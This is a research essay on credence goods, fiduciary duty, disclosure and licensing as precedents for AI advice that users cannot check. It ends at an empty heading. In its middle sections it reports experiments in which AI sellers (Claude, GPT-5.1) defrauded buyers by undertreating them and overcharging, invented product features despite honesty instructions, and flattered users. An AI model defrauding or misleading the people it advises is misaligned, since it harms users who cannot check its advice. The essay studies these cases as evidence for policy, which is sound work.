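# Fiduciary duties, disclosure and licensing as precedents for AI advice that users cannot check

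## Advice that clients cannot check and the rules made for it

People consult doctors, lawyers and financial advisers because they do not know enough to decide for themselves, and for the same reason they often cannot judge the advice they get. Courts and legislatures have dealt with this problem for centuries. They have required advisers to put the client first and disclose their own interests, licensed them, and in some trades banned the payments most likely to sway them. Many people now ask AI systems the same questions, and they are no better able to judge the answers. Whether the older rules could give AI companies a reason to make their systems honest depends on how the rules work, and how they have failed, with human advisers.

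Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland with the same X-ray. He was in his twenties and had almost perfect teeth. The X-ray showed one shallow spot of decay that had not gone past the enamel, and four reference dentists had told the researchers that he needed no filling. Under the Swiss guidelines, a dentist should leave such a spot alone, tell the patient to brush, and look again in a year (The Journalist's Resource, *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings*). Fifty of the 180 recommended fillings, at an average quoted cost of 535 francs (about $550). An ordinary patient would not have known that he didn't need one. He would have paid, the tooth would have felt fine afterwards, and he would probably have credited the filling.

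### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, which she has to buy and try. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which are services whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

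Car repairs are the standard example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) traces the problem to two causes. The seller knows more than the customer, and it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the repair, so whoever diagnoses the fault also profits from fixing it. Later events do not show whether the expert's advice was sound either. Brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early work just as well as ones he replaces on time, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) points out, and a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up.

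*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three things that can go wrong when customers cannot check an expert's advice. The customer may get more than he needs (overtreatment), get less than he needs (undertreatment), or pay for work that nobody did (overcharging). The paper mentions the old tip of asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that the mechanic changed something, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part can tell whether the change was needed. The paper also cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That gap is consistent with overtreatment, though doctors' families may differ from other families in more than knowledge.

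Advice can be hard to check even when the adviser sells nothing else. Unverifiable advice here means advice whose correctness the recipient cannot check at reasonable cost, before or after acting on it. The definition includes cost because almost anyone could, in principle, check a dentist's advice by seeing five more dentists.

Darby and Karni thought that reputation might keep experts honest, because an expert in a lasting "client relationship" would fear losing the client's future business and recommendations. But the client has to notice a problem before he can become dissatisfied. In a field experiment by the economist Henry Schneider, an undercover driver told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that he was about to leave. The prospect of repeat business cut the average diagnosis fee, which the driver could see, by about 37%, but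 it had no detectable effect on needless or missed repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), who describe the experiment in *Credence goods in the literature*, find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud in the wider literature either.

The prospect of repeat business may even encourage bad advice. Hubbard (2001) showed in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that motorists in California's market for vehicle emission inspections were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives garages a strong incentive to pass cars, including those that should fail. In the Swiss study, the patient hinted at a second opinion on some visits by mentioning that he had also sent his X-ray to an online dental service. This did not significantly change the rate of needless recommendations.

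### The legal tools

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another person's benefit. Trustees owe it to beneficiaries, company directors to their companies and lawyers to their clients. Its main parts are loyalty, which forbids the adviser to put his own or a third party's interest ahead of the client's, and care, which requires him to investigate and advise with the skill and diligence of a competent practitioner. (English lawyers tend to reserve "fiduciary" for loyalty and treat care as a separate duty; American usage covers both.) The duty of loyalty mainly concerns conflicts of interest, in which the adviser's gain depends on what he tells the client to do.

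Disclosure rules require advisers to tell clients about a conflict of interest, but not to remove it. A broker who earns a commission on a fund, for example, has to reveal the commission before the client buys. Disclosure also matters in fiduciary law, where a client who knows all the relevant facts may consent to an arrangement that the law would otherwise forbid. In both cases, the client gains a reason to doubt the advice but does not learn how much to doubt it.

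Under a licensing system, nobody may practise without permission from the state or a professional body. The licensing body sets the training and examinations for entry and can later end a career by withdrawing the licence. Each system has a regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not, and much legal argument is about which side a new service falls on. A licence is evidence of general competence, but it does not guarantee that a particular recommendation is sound, since the fifty dentists who recommended fillings presumably all had one.

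Liability for harm lets a client who has suffered a loss sue for compensation. He normally has to prove that the adviser fell below the proper standard and that this caused the loss. Warranties give sellers a similar incentive by contract. Liability had more effect than the other remedies in the laboratory market that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer doubt that it works as well outside the laboratory. Many diseases have no adequate treatment and recovery is partly luck, so a patient's failure to recover is weak evidence of bad treatment. Liability is even less effective against overtreatment, because a patient who never learns that his filling was unnecessary will not sue.

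In an outside audit, such as an audit of company accounts, a second expert inspects the work in the client's place and reports to someone other than the person who did it. The Swiss study was a kind of audit, and it worked because the researchers knew the right answer before they asked. But the auditor's work is also hard for outsiders to judge.

Bans on payments go after the conflict itself. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies, so that the person who prescribes a drug earns nothing from its sale. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report what can happen without such a separation: American doctors who acquired their own MRI scanners, and could bill for the scans, began to order many more of them. Economic theory gives a fairly exact account of what a ban should achieve. Suppose an expert can sell a dear treatment at price *p*ₕ and cost *c*ₕ, or a cheap one at price *p*ₗ and cost *c*ₗ.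 If the customer can see which treatment he got, the expert has no financial reason to prefer either when

*p*ₕ − *c*ₕ = *p*ₗ − *c*ₗ.

When one option carries a commission, an adviser no longer earns the same whichever option the client chooses. Banning commissions helps to restore that equality, but seldom fully. For example, a dentist with free appointments earns something from a filling and nothing from telling the patient to brush, whether or not anyone else is paying him.

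### How fiduciary law manages without grading the advice

A court that had to decide whether each piece of advice was good would have much the same difficulty as the client. Fiduciary law mostly avoids that question. The classic English example is *Keech v Sandford*, a Chancery judgment from 1726. A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused because the lease covered only profits, so he could not seize goods for unpaid rent and would have had to rely on a promise to pay, which a child could not give. The trustee then took the lease for himself.

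The Lord Chancellor did not find fraud, and there was clear proof that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child. He nevertheless ordered the trustee to hand the lease to the child and account for the profits. He conceded that this might seem hard, since it made the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, few beneficiaries would get renewals. An outsider cannot tell how hard a trustee pressed the landlord, or whether he was glad of the refusal. The court therefore did not try to judge the trustee's effort, and instead removed what he could gain by not trying.

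Modern English law states this as two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises it, fiduciaries must not put themselves where their own interests conflict, or may conflict, with their duties. Under the no-profit rule, they must account for every profit they make because of their position, unless the client has given fully informed consent (Lewis Silkin, *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partner*, 2025). In *Rukhadze*, three men engaged to pursue a business opportunity for their principal pursued it for themselves and earned around $170 million. The courts let them keep a quarter for their work and ordered them to hand over the rest (Blackstone Chambers, *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another*, 2025).

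The UK Supreme Court has refused to let fiduciaries keep profits that they would have made anyway, without any breach. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) explains that a sufficient link between the duty and the profit is enough, even if the principal would have earned the same money or would have agreed if asked. This is a considerable advantage for clients who cannot check the advice they get, because they need not prove that it was bad or that they lost by it. They need to show a duty, a gain that can be traced through bank accounts, and a link between the two.

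However, the remedy is a weak deterrent on its own because it only takes back what the fiduciary gained. If a disloyal act brings in a sum *G* and the chance of discovery is *p*, the adviser still expects to keep (1 − *p*)*G*, which is zero only if discovery is certain. Where clients do not notice the disloyalty, *p* may be small. Fines, legal costs or the loss of a licence have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

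The duty of care needs different treatment, because a careless adviser may gain nothing that a court could take. Judges examine the process, asking what the adviser looked into, what he knew at the time, and whether a competent colleague might have done the same. An investment's later gain or loss does not settle whether the adviser was careless. Similarly, an English court trying a doctor for negligence asks, broadly, whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what he did. The weakness of this approach is that it lets through mistakes that the whole profession shares.

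None of this helps a client whose adviser is not a fiduciary. On 1 August 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, which concerned commissions that lenders had paid to car dealers for arranging customers' loans. The dealers had disclosed the commissions partly or not at all. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions* describes the issue as whether they were bribes or secret profits in breach of fiduciary duty. The court held that they were neither, because the dealers were sellers at arm's length who had never promised the customer undivided loyalty. Customers could still challenge a loan as unfair under consumer credit law, and in October 2025 the financial regulator proposed an industry-wide redress scheme (RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* describes both). But the strict rule of *Keech* did not apply, even though customers could hardly have known about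 the payments.

### Disloyal advice and honest error

Disloyal advice is skewed towards the interest of the adviser or of a third party who pays him, while honest error is wrong advice from an adviser who is simply mistaken. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer class all fifty Swiss dentists' recommendations as fraudulent because the patient needed no treatment, but that does not rule out honest error. The fifty named at least 13 different teeth between them. A dentist who read the X-ray correctly and only wanted the fee had an obvious choice in the one tooth with a visible spot, so the spread of answers looks at least partly like bad diagnosis.

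There is also evidence for the other reading. Dentists who could offer an early appointment recommended fillings more often, and each extra day of waiting time lowered the likelihood by more than one percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues take this as a sign that spare capacity drives overtreatment. They may be right, but some dentists may have emptier diaries because they are bad at their job. Any bias need not be deliberate, since a dentist with a free afternoon may sincerely see decay that he would have overlooked in a busy week. His advice is still disloyal in the sense used here.

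The difference between disloyalty and incompetence matters because a rule may catch one and miss the other. The no-profit rule caught the trustee in *Keech*, who had committed no fraud, but it does not cover an adviser who gives wrong advice and gains nothing from it. Examinations and negligence suits target incompetence, so a skilled but dishonest adviser can pass the examinations and avoid the suits. An audit with a known right answer detects both faults but does not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a paired test, which puts the same request to an adviser with and without a suspected influence and compares the answers. A study in Chinese hospitals by the economist Lu, summarised by Gottschalk and colleagues, came close to this design. Test patients varied whether they were insured and whether they meant to buy the drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions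 for insured patients only when the doctors stood to receive a kickback, a pattern that ignorance of medicine would not explain.

### Unverifiable advice from AI systems

People can check many of the answers they get from an AI system. They can run a program to see whether it crashes, or show a translation to a bilingual friend. Other answers are advice they cannot verify. If a saver asks which of two pension funds to choose, thirty years of market noise will hide the quality of the answer. A tenant who asks whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer never learns what a court would have awarded. A woman who is told that the mole on her arm can wait will be unable to tell for a long time whether the advice was good.

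Several parties may have a role in such an answer. In the pension case, the saver is the user. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to the public, such as a bank with a chat window in its app. One firm may be both. An advertiser, such as a fund manager, may pay to have its product mentioned. The model owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over, so any duty with a financial sanction has to fall on one of the firms. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes assigning duties according to who controls what. Whoever sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in setting them, and whoever monitors and revises the system would owe care and good faith.

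AI advice can be mistaken or disloyal. Recommending the worse fund is an honest error if it results from outdated training data, but it is disloyal if it results from the fund manager's payment, whether the bias came from the developer's training or the deployer's instructions. A less obvious conflict resembles the one in the Californian garages. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of the answers, and a person who cannot check an answer may well rate it by how welcome it is. Lange cites research that found sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, to be a systematic feature of assistants trained this way. Users cannot inspect the training, so they cannot tell a flattering answer from a sound one that happens to please them. When users download a model and run it on their own machines, it is unclear who would owe the duty, and Lange leaves that case open.

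## A laboratory market for expert services with human and AI sellers

Outsiders seldom know what each client in a real market needed, so they find it hard to tell which rule keeps experts honest. Economists therefore build small markets in the laboratory, where they can change one rule at a time. They assign each client's problem at random, so they know which service was right and can count the frauds. Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, with 936 students. Other researchers have since put AI systems into almost the same experiment, first as sellers and then as both sellers and clients.

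### The game and its prices

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but he does not know which. The seller can diagnose it accurately at no cost. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a costly treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. Sellers post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The buyer then either commits to a seller or stays out and keeps 1.6. If he commits, the seller chooses both the treatment and the bill. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing, but he pays either way.

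This allows undertreatment (the cheap treatment for a big problem), overtreatment (the costly treatment for a small problem) and overcharging (the cheap treatment billed as the costly one).

The experimenters compare two rules with a market that has neither. Under "verifiability", the buyer sees which treatment he got, so the seller cannot overcharge by billing for a different one. But the buyer still does not know whether he needed that treatment, so the seller can undertreat or overtreat him. Under "liability", the seller has to solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment but not overtreatment or overcharging.

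Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, has four sellers compete for four buyers in a single round, and a seller whom nobody chooses earns nothing. Suppose that sellers care only about money and that buyers know it. With no rule, a seller does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging everyone the higher price *p*. The buyer has an even chance of a solved problem and pays *p* for certain, so he expects

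½ × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*.

The buyer enters the market only if he expects to earn at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price he will accept is 3. At that price he earns 2 on average, the seller earns 1, and big problems go unsolved.

With liability, the seller always solves the problem, and the buyer earns 10 − *p*. The seller still charges the higher price every time, but his average cost is now ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4. Competition drives *p* down to 5, the lowest whole number that leaves him a profit, so the buyer earns 5. Every seller overcharges every buyer with a small problem, but this does buyers no harm on average because competition has already lowered the price enough to offset the overcharge.

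Verifiability should in theory work just as well. At prices of 3 and 7 the seller earns 1 on either treatment, so he has no financial reason to prefer one. If he then treats honestly, the buyer pays 5 on average and again earns 5. If a seller's prices favour one treatment, buyers will expect him to provide it every time. That would leave them 3 if he always provides the costly treatment at a price of 7, or 2 if he always provides the cheap one at a price of 3, so they will go to a competitor.

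### What human sellers did

The students in the 2011 experiment played 16 rounds. Dulleck and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of possible gains that the market achieved, counting only gains beyond what everyone could have earned by staying out. When the experimenters matched each buyer with one seller at random, efficiency was 0.18 with no rule and 0.84 with liability. When buyers could choose among four sellers, it was 0.13 with no rule and 0.92 with liability. Efficiency under verifiability was far lower than theory predicts, at 0.16 with random matching and 0.34 with competition.

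The prices partly explain this. Under verifiability with random matching, sellers posted prices with equal profit on both treatments only about 4% of the time. They most often posted 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the costly one, which would give buyer and seller 3 each on average if the seller were honest. But the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the costly one, so he has an incentive to undertreat. Sellers in this market undertreated 60% of the buyers who had big problems.

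Even when both treatments earned sellers the same profit, they overtreated 40% of the buyers with small problems. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who treats a small problem honestly earns 2 while the buyer earns 6, whereas the needless costly treatment leaves both with 2. Bans on commissions also aim to make an adviser's pay the same whatever they recommend. This removes one reason for bad advice, but the adviser may still have others. Given their result, Dulleck and colleagues also concede in the 2011 paper, "somewhat ironically", that the old tip of asking the mechanic for the replaced part, which two of the three had recommended in 2006, cannot be an effective remedy.

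Human sellers varied widely. 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds under random matching, when no rule obliged them to. Competition brought more buyers into the unregulated market (73% instead of 45%), but sellers undertreated at least as often as without it. Letting buyers recognise a seller from earlier rounds also raised trade, to 63%, but sellers still undertreated more than half of the big problems. The authors suspect that the chance to build a reputation can make buyers too trusting.

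With random matching, liability raised the average price paid from 7.08 to 7.77. Buyers still earned more with the rule, 2.12 a round instead of 1.00. Without it, they would have done better to stay out of the market and earn 1.6.

### Claude as the seller

Erlei first ran the one-round game with about 300 human sellers and 300 human buyers, recruited online in the United States. He then replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, and told it that its only objective was to maximise its own payoff. He also told it that a real person would receive its earnings and that its choices would affect real buyers. The buyers knew they were dealing with an AI system.

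Markets with human sellers reached an efficiency of 0.61 with no rule, 0.65 with verifiability and 0.84 with liability. The figures were 0.37, 0.39 and 0.84 with "untrained" Claude sellers, which received only the instructions and no records of earlier rounds.

Unlike the scale used in 2011, Erlei's counts what buyers earn by staying out of the market. A market with no trade therefore scores about 0.27, because its four buyers keep 1.6 each out of a possible total of 24. With no rule, human sellers and their buyers achieved a little under half of the possible gains above that baseline, and Claude and its buyers achieved about a seventh.

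With no rule, 66% of buyers approached a human seller but only 44 to 50% approached Claude, depending on the version, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from how the sellers treated the buyers who approached them. Around 30% of the human sellers meant to defraud at least one buyer, whereas Claude gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged for the costly one. Under liability, the gap in trust disappeared, and 77 or 78% of buyers approached the seller, whether human or Claude.

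A rule that guarantees buyers a sound result can still leave them with an unfair price. Under liability, Claude always charged its asking price of 8 for the costly treatment. This left the buyer 2, barely more than he would have had by staying out, though in theory competition should have left him 5. Efficiency was equal, but buyers earned less than they did with human sellers, and the people Claude played for earned more.

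In another version, Erlei gave Claude the records of 300 human choices. Under verifiability, Claude then copied a common human price pair, 4 and 8, which earns the seller 2 on either treatment. Buyers seem to have read this as a sign of honesty, since they entered the market as often as they did with human sellers (67% against 66%). Claude then gave all of them the cheap treatment, including those with big problems, although the honest choice would have earned it just as much. This conduct does not fit well into the law's categories. It was not an honest error, because the diagnosis was always right, and there would be no extra profit to take back under a no-profit rule like the one in *Keech*.

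The wording of the experiment may explain some of this. The instructions referred to "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model not to break character, so its conduct may be a poor guide to how it would answer a saver who asks about a pension. But Claude still defrauded buyers much of the time in simulations where Erlei left the objective blank. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), by contrast, AI agents from several model families haggled over prices and did not exploit their private information in the way game theory predicts. AI sellers do not cheat in every setting, and their instructions can greatly affect whether they do.

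### When buyers can see the AI's objective

Buyers can in principle read the instructions a seller gives to an AI system, though they can't see a human seller's intentions. Erlei tested what happens when buyers read those instructions. Human sellers could now delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. In one version, Claude always had the self-interested objective. In the other, sellers chose among four prompts, including maximising the seller's payoff, maximising the combined payoff of seller and buyer, and caring only about fairness between the two. Most sellers delegated, and slightly more did so when they could choose the prompt. The self-interested and total-payoff objectives were the most popular, and about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness.

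The total-payoff objective is valuable to a buyer who believes the seller follows it. For a big problem, the costly treatment adds 10 − 6 = 4 to the total payoff, while the cheap one reduces it by 2. For a small problem, the cheap treatment adds 8 and the costly one adds 4. A seller that maximises the total will therefore always give the right treatment. It may still overcharge, since that only moves money from the buyer to the seller, but the buyer has the same protection against undertreatment that liability would give him.

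The table shows the efficiency of these mixed markets, in which buyers could choose between human sellers and sellers who had delegated to Claude.

| Claude's objective | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller, shown to buyers | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Chosen by the seller, hidden | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Always self-interested, shown to buyers | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
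| Always self-interested, hidden | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Without liability, showing buyers the chosen objective raised efficiency by about 20 points. Under liability, the differences were not statistically significant. A choice of objectives did not help when buyers could not see it. Buyers then chose by price, and the self-interested Claude was the cheapest, with prices of 3 and 5 compared with 4 and 8 for the total-payoff version. With no rule, 53% of buyers chose a self-interested Claude when objectives were hidden and 11% when they were visible. The share choosing the total-payoff version rose from 20% to 58%.

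Sellers might not want this openness. With no rule, they earned most (1.9 each) when Claude was self-interested and buyers did not know it. Buyers in that market earned 1.2, less than if they had stayed out. When buyers could see the objective a seller had chosen for Claude, sellers earned 1.5 and buyers 2.9. Sellers as a group therefore had a reason to resist disclosure, although once disclosure applied to everyone, they earned more when they could choose Claude's objective than when Claude was always self-interested. Under verifiability this conflict disappeared, because sellers earned most when buyers could see the chosen objective.

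Buyers learn more from this kind of disclosure than from a broker's disclosure of his commission, because Erlei's buyers saw the instruction that the seller's system would use to choose their treatment.

### AI systems on both sides

Buyers may also use AI systems to shop for them, and these might be harder to cheat. In Erlei's simulations with Claude in both roles, all AI buyers approached a seller when sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. The buyers expected cheating even from sellers whose hidden objective would have made them honest.

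Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. In a single round with no rule, buyers again avoided all sellers except those with the total-payoff objective, who offered the treatments at cost. Under liability, every buyer again entered the market. But under verifiability, GPT-5.1 buyers all went to sellers with no stated objective, who cheated them, and avoided self-interested sellers whose prices gave equal profit on both treatments. The buyers were looking at how high the prices were rather than at the incentives those prices gave the seller.

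Over 16 rounds this habit became expensive. Prices fell, nearly all buyers entered the market, and sellers without an objective that included the buyer kept cheating. Recognising individual sellers did not reliably help buyers. With self-interested sellers and no rule, four buyers together earned 160 over the 16 rounds if they could not tell the sellers apart and 55 if they could. They would have earned 102 by staying out. The effect was reversed with sellers who had no stated objective, and buyers earned 184 when they could recognise sellers and 103 when they could not.

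Erlei and Meub compare their results with the 2011 data, using the 2011 measure of efficiency. In the unregulated market with competing sellers whom customers could not recognise, human sellers in 2011 undertreated 73% of big problems. GPT-5.1 undertreated practically all of them when it was self-interested or had no stated objective, 2% when its objective was fairness and 6% when its objective was to maximise the total. Efficiency was 0.13 for the humans, about 0.5 for the two dishonest versions of GPT-5.1 and almost 0.9 for the two honest ones.

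Erlei and Meub report a total income of roughly 15 a round for markets with self-interested sellers, who almost always undertreated. That figure is hard to accept. If every buyer gets the cheap treatment, an average trade creates ½ × 10 − 2 = 3, so four buyers and their sellers can together earn only about 12 a round. Unless the draw happened to favour small problems, there is an error somewhere in the income figures, and the fraud rates are safer evidence. By that measure, a one-line instruction moved GPT-5.1 from near-total fraud to near-total honesty, a far larger difference than any rule produced among human sellers.

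Honest sellers did not always make money, however. In the unregulated market, those that maximised the total payoff set their prices so low that they made a loss, which a real firm could not sustain. Under verifiability, sellers with the fairness objective earned 0.85 a round, compared with 0.54 for self-interested sellers and 0.69 for those with no stated objective, so a firm would have had a commercial reason to choose the honest instruction.

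### Enforcement outside the laboratory

The game enforces liability through software that removes the option to undertreat, so no buyer has to notice a failure, prove it and collect. Suppose instead that a cheated buyer has to sue, and recovers 10, the value he lost, with probability *q*. Undertreating saves the seller 4, so it is still profitable if 10*q* is less than 4, which means that fewer than four cheated buyers in ten win their case. Dulleck and colleagues warn that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets. A court often cannot measure whether a treatment worked (a patient may struggle to prove that he is still in pain, for example), and the result may depend partly on what the patient did afterwards.

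The game also assumes that experts always diagnose correctly. Real advisers can make honest mistakes, and a rule that punishes every failure punishes those too. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* models experts who may misread the problem, and in that model payments for failed treatment have an ambiguous effect on whether clients get the right service. One danger is overtreatment, since an unsure expert can protect himself by always choosing the costly option. An AI system whose developer had to pay for every missed illness might similarly send every user with a mole to a dermatologist.

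A more important difference for unverifiable advice is that buyers in these experiments learn from their payoff whether the seller solved their problem. Of those whom a seller had undertreated, 32% entered the market again in the next round, against 57% of those who had been treated adequately. The saver with two pension funds gets no such signal. Market substitutes for liability also depend on this feedback. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with GPT-4o agents in which sellers staked money on their claims, and a buyer could win the stake by paying a small fee to challenge a false claim. This reduced deception, but each buyer learned the product's true quality after the purchase and so knew when a challenge would succeed.

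Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, try to manage with less. Their simulated platform never learns whether an AI merchant's product claims are true and sees only complaints. Leaving out random noise, the complaint rate is

*D* = *aH* + *b*(1 − *H*),

where *H* is the harm done, *a* is the chance that a misled buyer complains and *b* is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The platform ignores complaints up to about the level of *b* and lowers a merchant's rating for any above it. Together with a short reminder to the merchant whenever its rating fell, this sharply reduced invented claims. But it works only if misled buyers complain more often than satisfied ones. If they cannot tell that anyone has misled them, *a* equals *b*, and *D* stays at *b* however much harm the merchant does. The Swiss patients with needless fillings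 would have been satisfied customers on this measure.

Disclosure of an AI's objective has a similar weakness, because a real firm could announce that its assistant puts the customer first and instruct it otherwise. In Erlei's experiment, the objective that buyers saw was always true, because the experimenter both gave it to Claude and displayed it. The sellers did not know that buyers might see it, so they had no reason to choose one to impress them. If every seller can freely make the same announcement, whether or not it is true, buyers learn nothing from it. Erlei accepts that without regulation buyers would probably treat such statements as cheap talk.

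A truthful announcement may not be enough either, because an instruction does not fully determine how a model behaves. Yang and colleagues told their AI merchants to be honest, but under competitive pressure the merchants still invented product features at rates of 63 to 80%, depending on the model. In a milder case from Erlei's own simulations, Claude with the fairness objective undertreated about half of the big problems under verifiability. A buyer with a big problem who had read and trusted its instructions would have had only about an even chance of the right treatment. For a disclosed objective to be worth as much as it was in the laboratory, someone other than the seller would need to check both the instruction and whether the system follows it.

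## Fiduciary duty for American financial advisers

In the laboratory, a computer enforced the rules on every seller, but only some of the professionals who advise American savers owe them a fiduciary duty. Others do much the same work without one, and the government has tried for more than fifteen years to close the gap. These uneven rules let economists compare the advice that savers get with and without the duty.

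### Advisers and brokers

Investment advisers register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and owe their clients loyalty and care. Broker-dealers come under a separate 1934 statute, state law and the rules of FINRA, the industry's private regulator. The 1940 Act excludes most brokers because lawmakers thought of them as carrying out clients' orders. Brokers have since become advisers in all but name, and they usually earn commissions.

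The 1940 Act does not spell out a fiduciary duty, so the courts had to work out how much it required of advisers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers. It bought shares for itself shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold at a profit once the recommendation had pushed up the price. Traders call this scalping. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, sought an injunction to make the firm disclose these trades to its subscribers. The lower courts refused. Bronston's *Securities-Investment Advisers Act of 1940-Antifraud Provisions Interpreted* summarises the appeal court's view that an adviser had no affirmative duty to reveal his own holdings in a stock he recommended.

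The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that scalping "operates as a fraud or deceit upon any client or prospective client". It did not require the SEC to prove that the firm had meant to harm anyone or that any subscriber had lost money. The SEC therefore did not have to assess whether the recommendations were good, much as the Lord Chancellor had avoided a similar question in *Keech*. The remedy was milder than in *Keech*, because the injunction would require the firm to disclose its trading but not to hand over its profits.

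Previously, brokers had to meet only the suitability standard. If six annuities suited a retired teacher, her broker could sell her the one that paid him most. The SEC adopted a stricter rule on 5 June 2019, which it describes in a guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019). A broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer must now act in the customer's best interest and may not put his own interest ahead of it. To satisfy this duty, he must meet four narrower obligations, which FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* lists as care, disclosure, conflict of interest and compliance.

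The SEC could have put brokers under the same duty as advisers. According to Groom Law Group's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Related Rules* (2022), it preferred a "fiduciary-like" standard that would preserve brokers' business of charging by the transaction. One difference is that an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship, while a broker's applies only when he makes a recommendation, according to an SEC staff bulletin. A broker who sold a customer a good fund in 2021 does not normally have to tell her in 2024 that it has become a poor one.

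SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the brokers' trade association, points out that the SEC left out a stricter phrase that would have required brokers to advise "without regard to" their own interest. Under that phrase, a broker would have to choose as though no product paid him anything. Under the rule as adopted, he can presumably let the commission decide between two products that serve the customer equally well. When nobody can check the advice, many products can seem equally good even when one would serve the customer better.

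### Annuity sales on either side of a state border

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, measured how a fiduciary duty affects the advice given. They studied sales of deferred annuities, in which a saver pays money to an insurer, which invests it and later pays it back as an income or a lump sum. In a variable annuity, the saver picks funds from a menu and pays several layers of fees. A fixed indexed annuity typically credits interest tied to a share index, between a floor and a cap. Few savers could work out which is worth more. To value each contract, Bhattacharya and colleagues needed its fees, the past returns of the underlying funds and a program that found the best way to use its options.

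The researchers used sales from 2013 to 2015, before Regulation Best Interest, provided by one of the five largest annuity companies. Courts in some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries, while brokers in other states only had to recommend suitable products. Because savers in different states may want different products, the researchers looked only at counties along state borders where the law changed, which left them with 22,472 contracts.

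They also had a control group. Some professionals register as both brokers and advisers, and federal law makes them fiduciaries on both sides of the border. Let *B* be the average return on annuities that brokers sold and *D* the average on those that the dually registered sold, with 1 for states where brokers had the duty and 0 for states where they did not. The effect of the duty is then

(*B*₁ − *B*₀) − (*D*₁ − *D*₀).

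Anything else that changes at the border, such as local tastes, should move both groups alike and cancel out.

The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year. The average return was 2.8%. Most of the difference came from brokers, while dually registered advisers sold much the same annuities on both sides. On the average broker's contract of about $119,000, the gain is roughly $300 in the first year and compounds to about 5% more money over twenty years. A saver would hardly notice the missing $300, and he never sees the annuity that a more loyal broker would have sold him.

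Surveys had found that people often cannot tell which kind of professional they are dealing with. This makes the comparison more reliable, because careful savers are unlikely to have sought out fiduciaries. The estimate has a standard error of 11 basis points, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from a few basis points to nearly fifty. It also comes from a single company's products and assumes that savers use their contracts perfectly. When the researchers allowed for some savers cashing out early and paying a penalty, the gain was 23 basis points.

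Brokers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities. The variable annuities they sold tended to offer more funds and better-rated ones. Lawyers in other fiduciary cases have cited these features, along with low fees, as evidence that a fiduciary did his job. Brokers may therefore have improved the features that a court or an arbitrator could check, and in this market those improvements were associated with better returns.

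### Better advice or fewer firms

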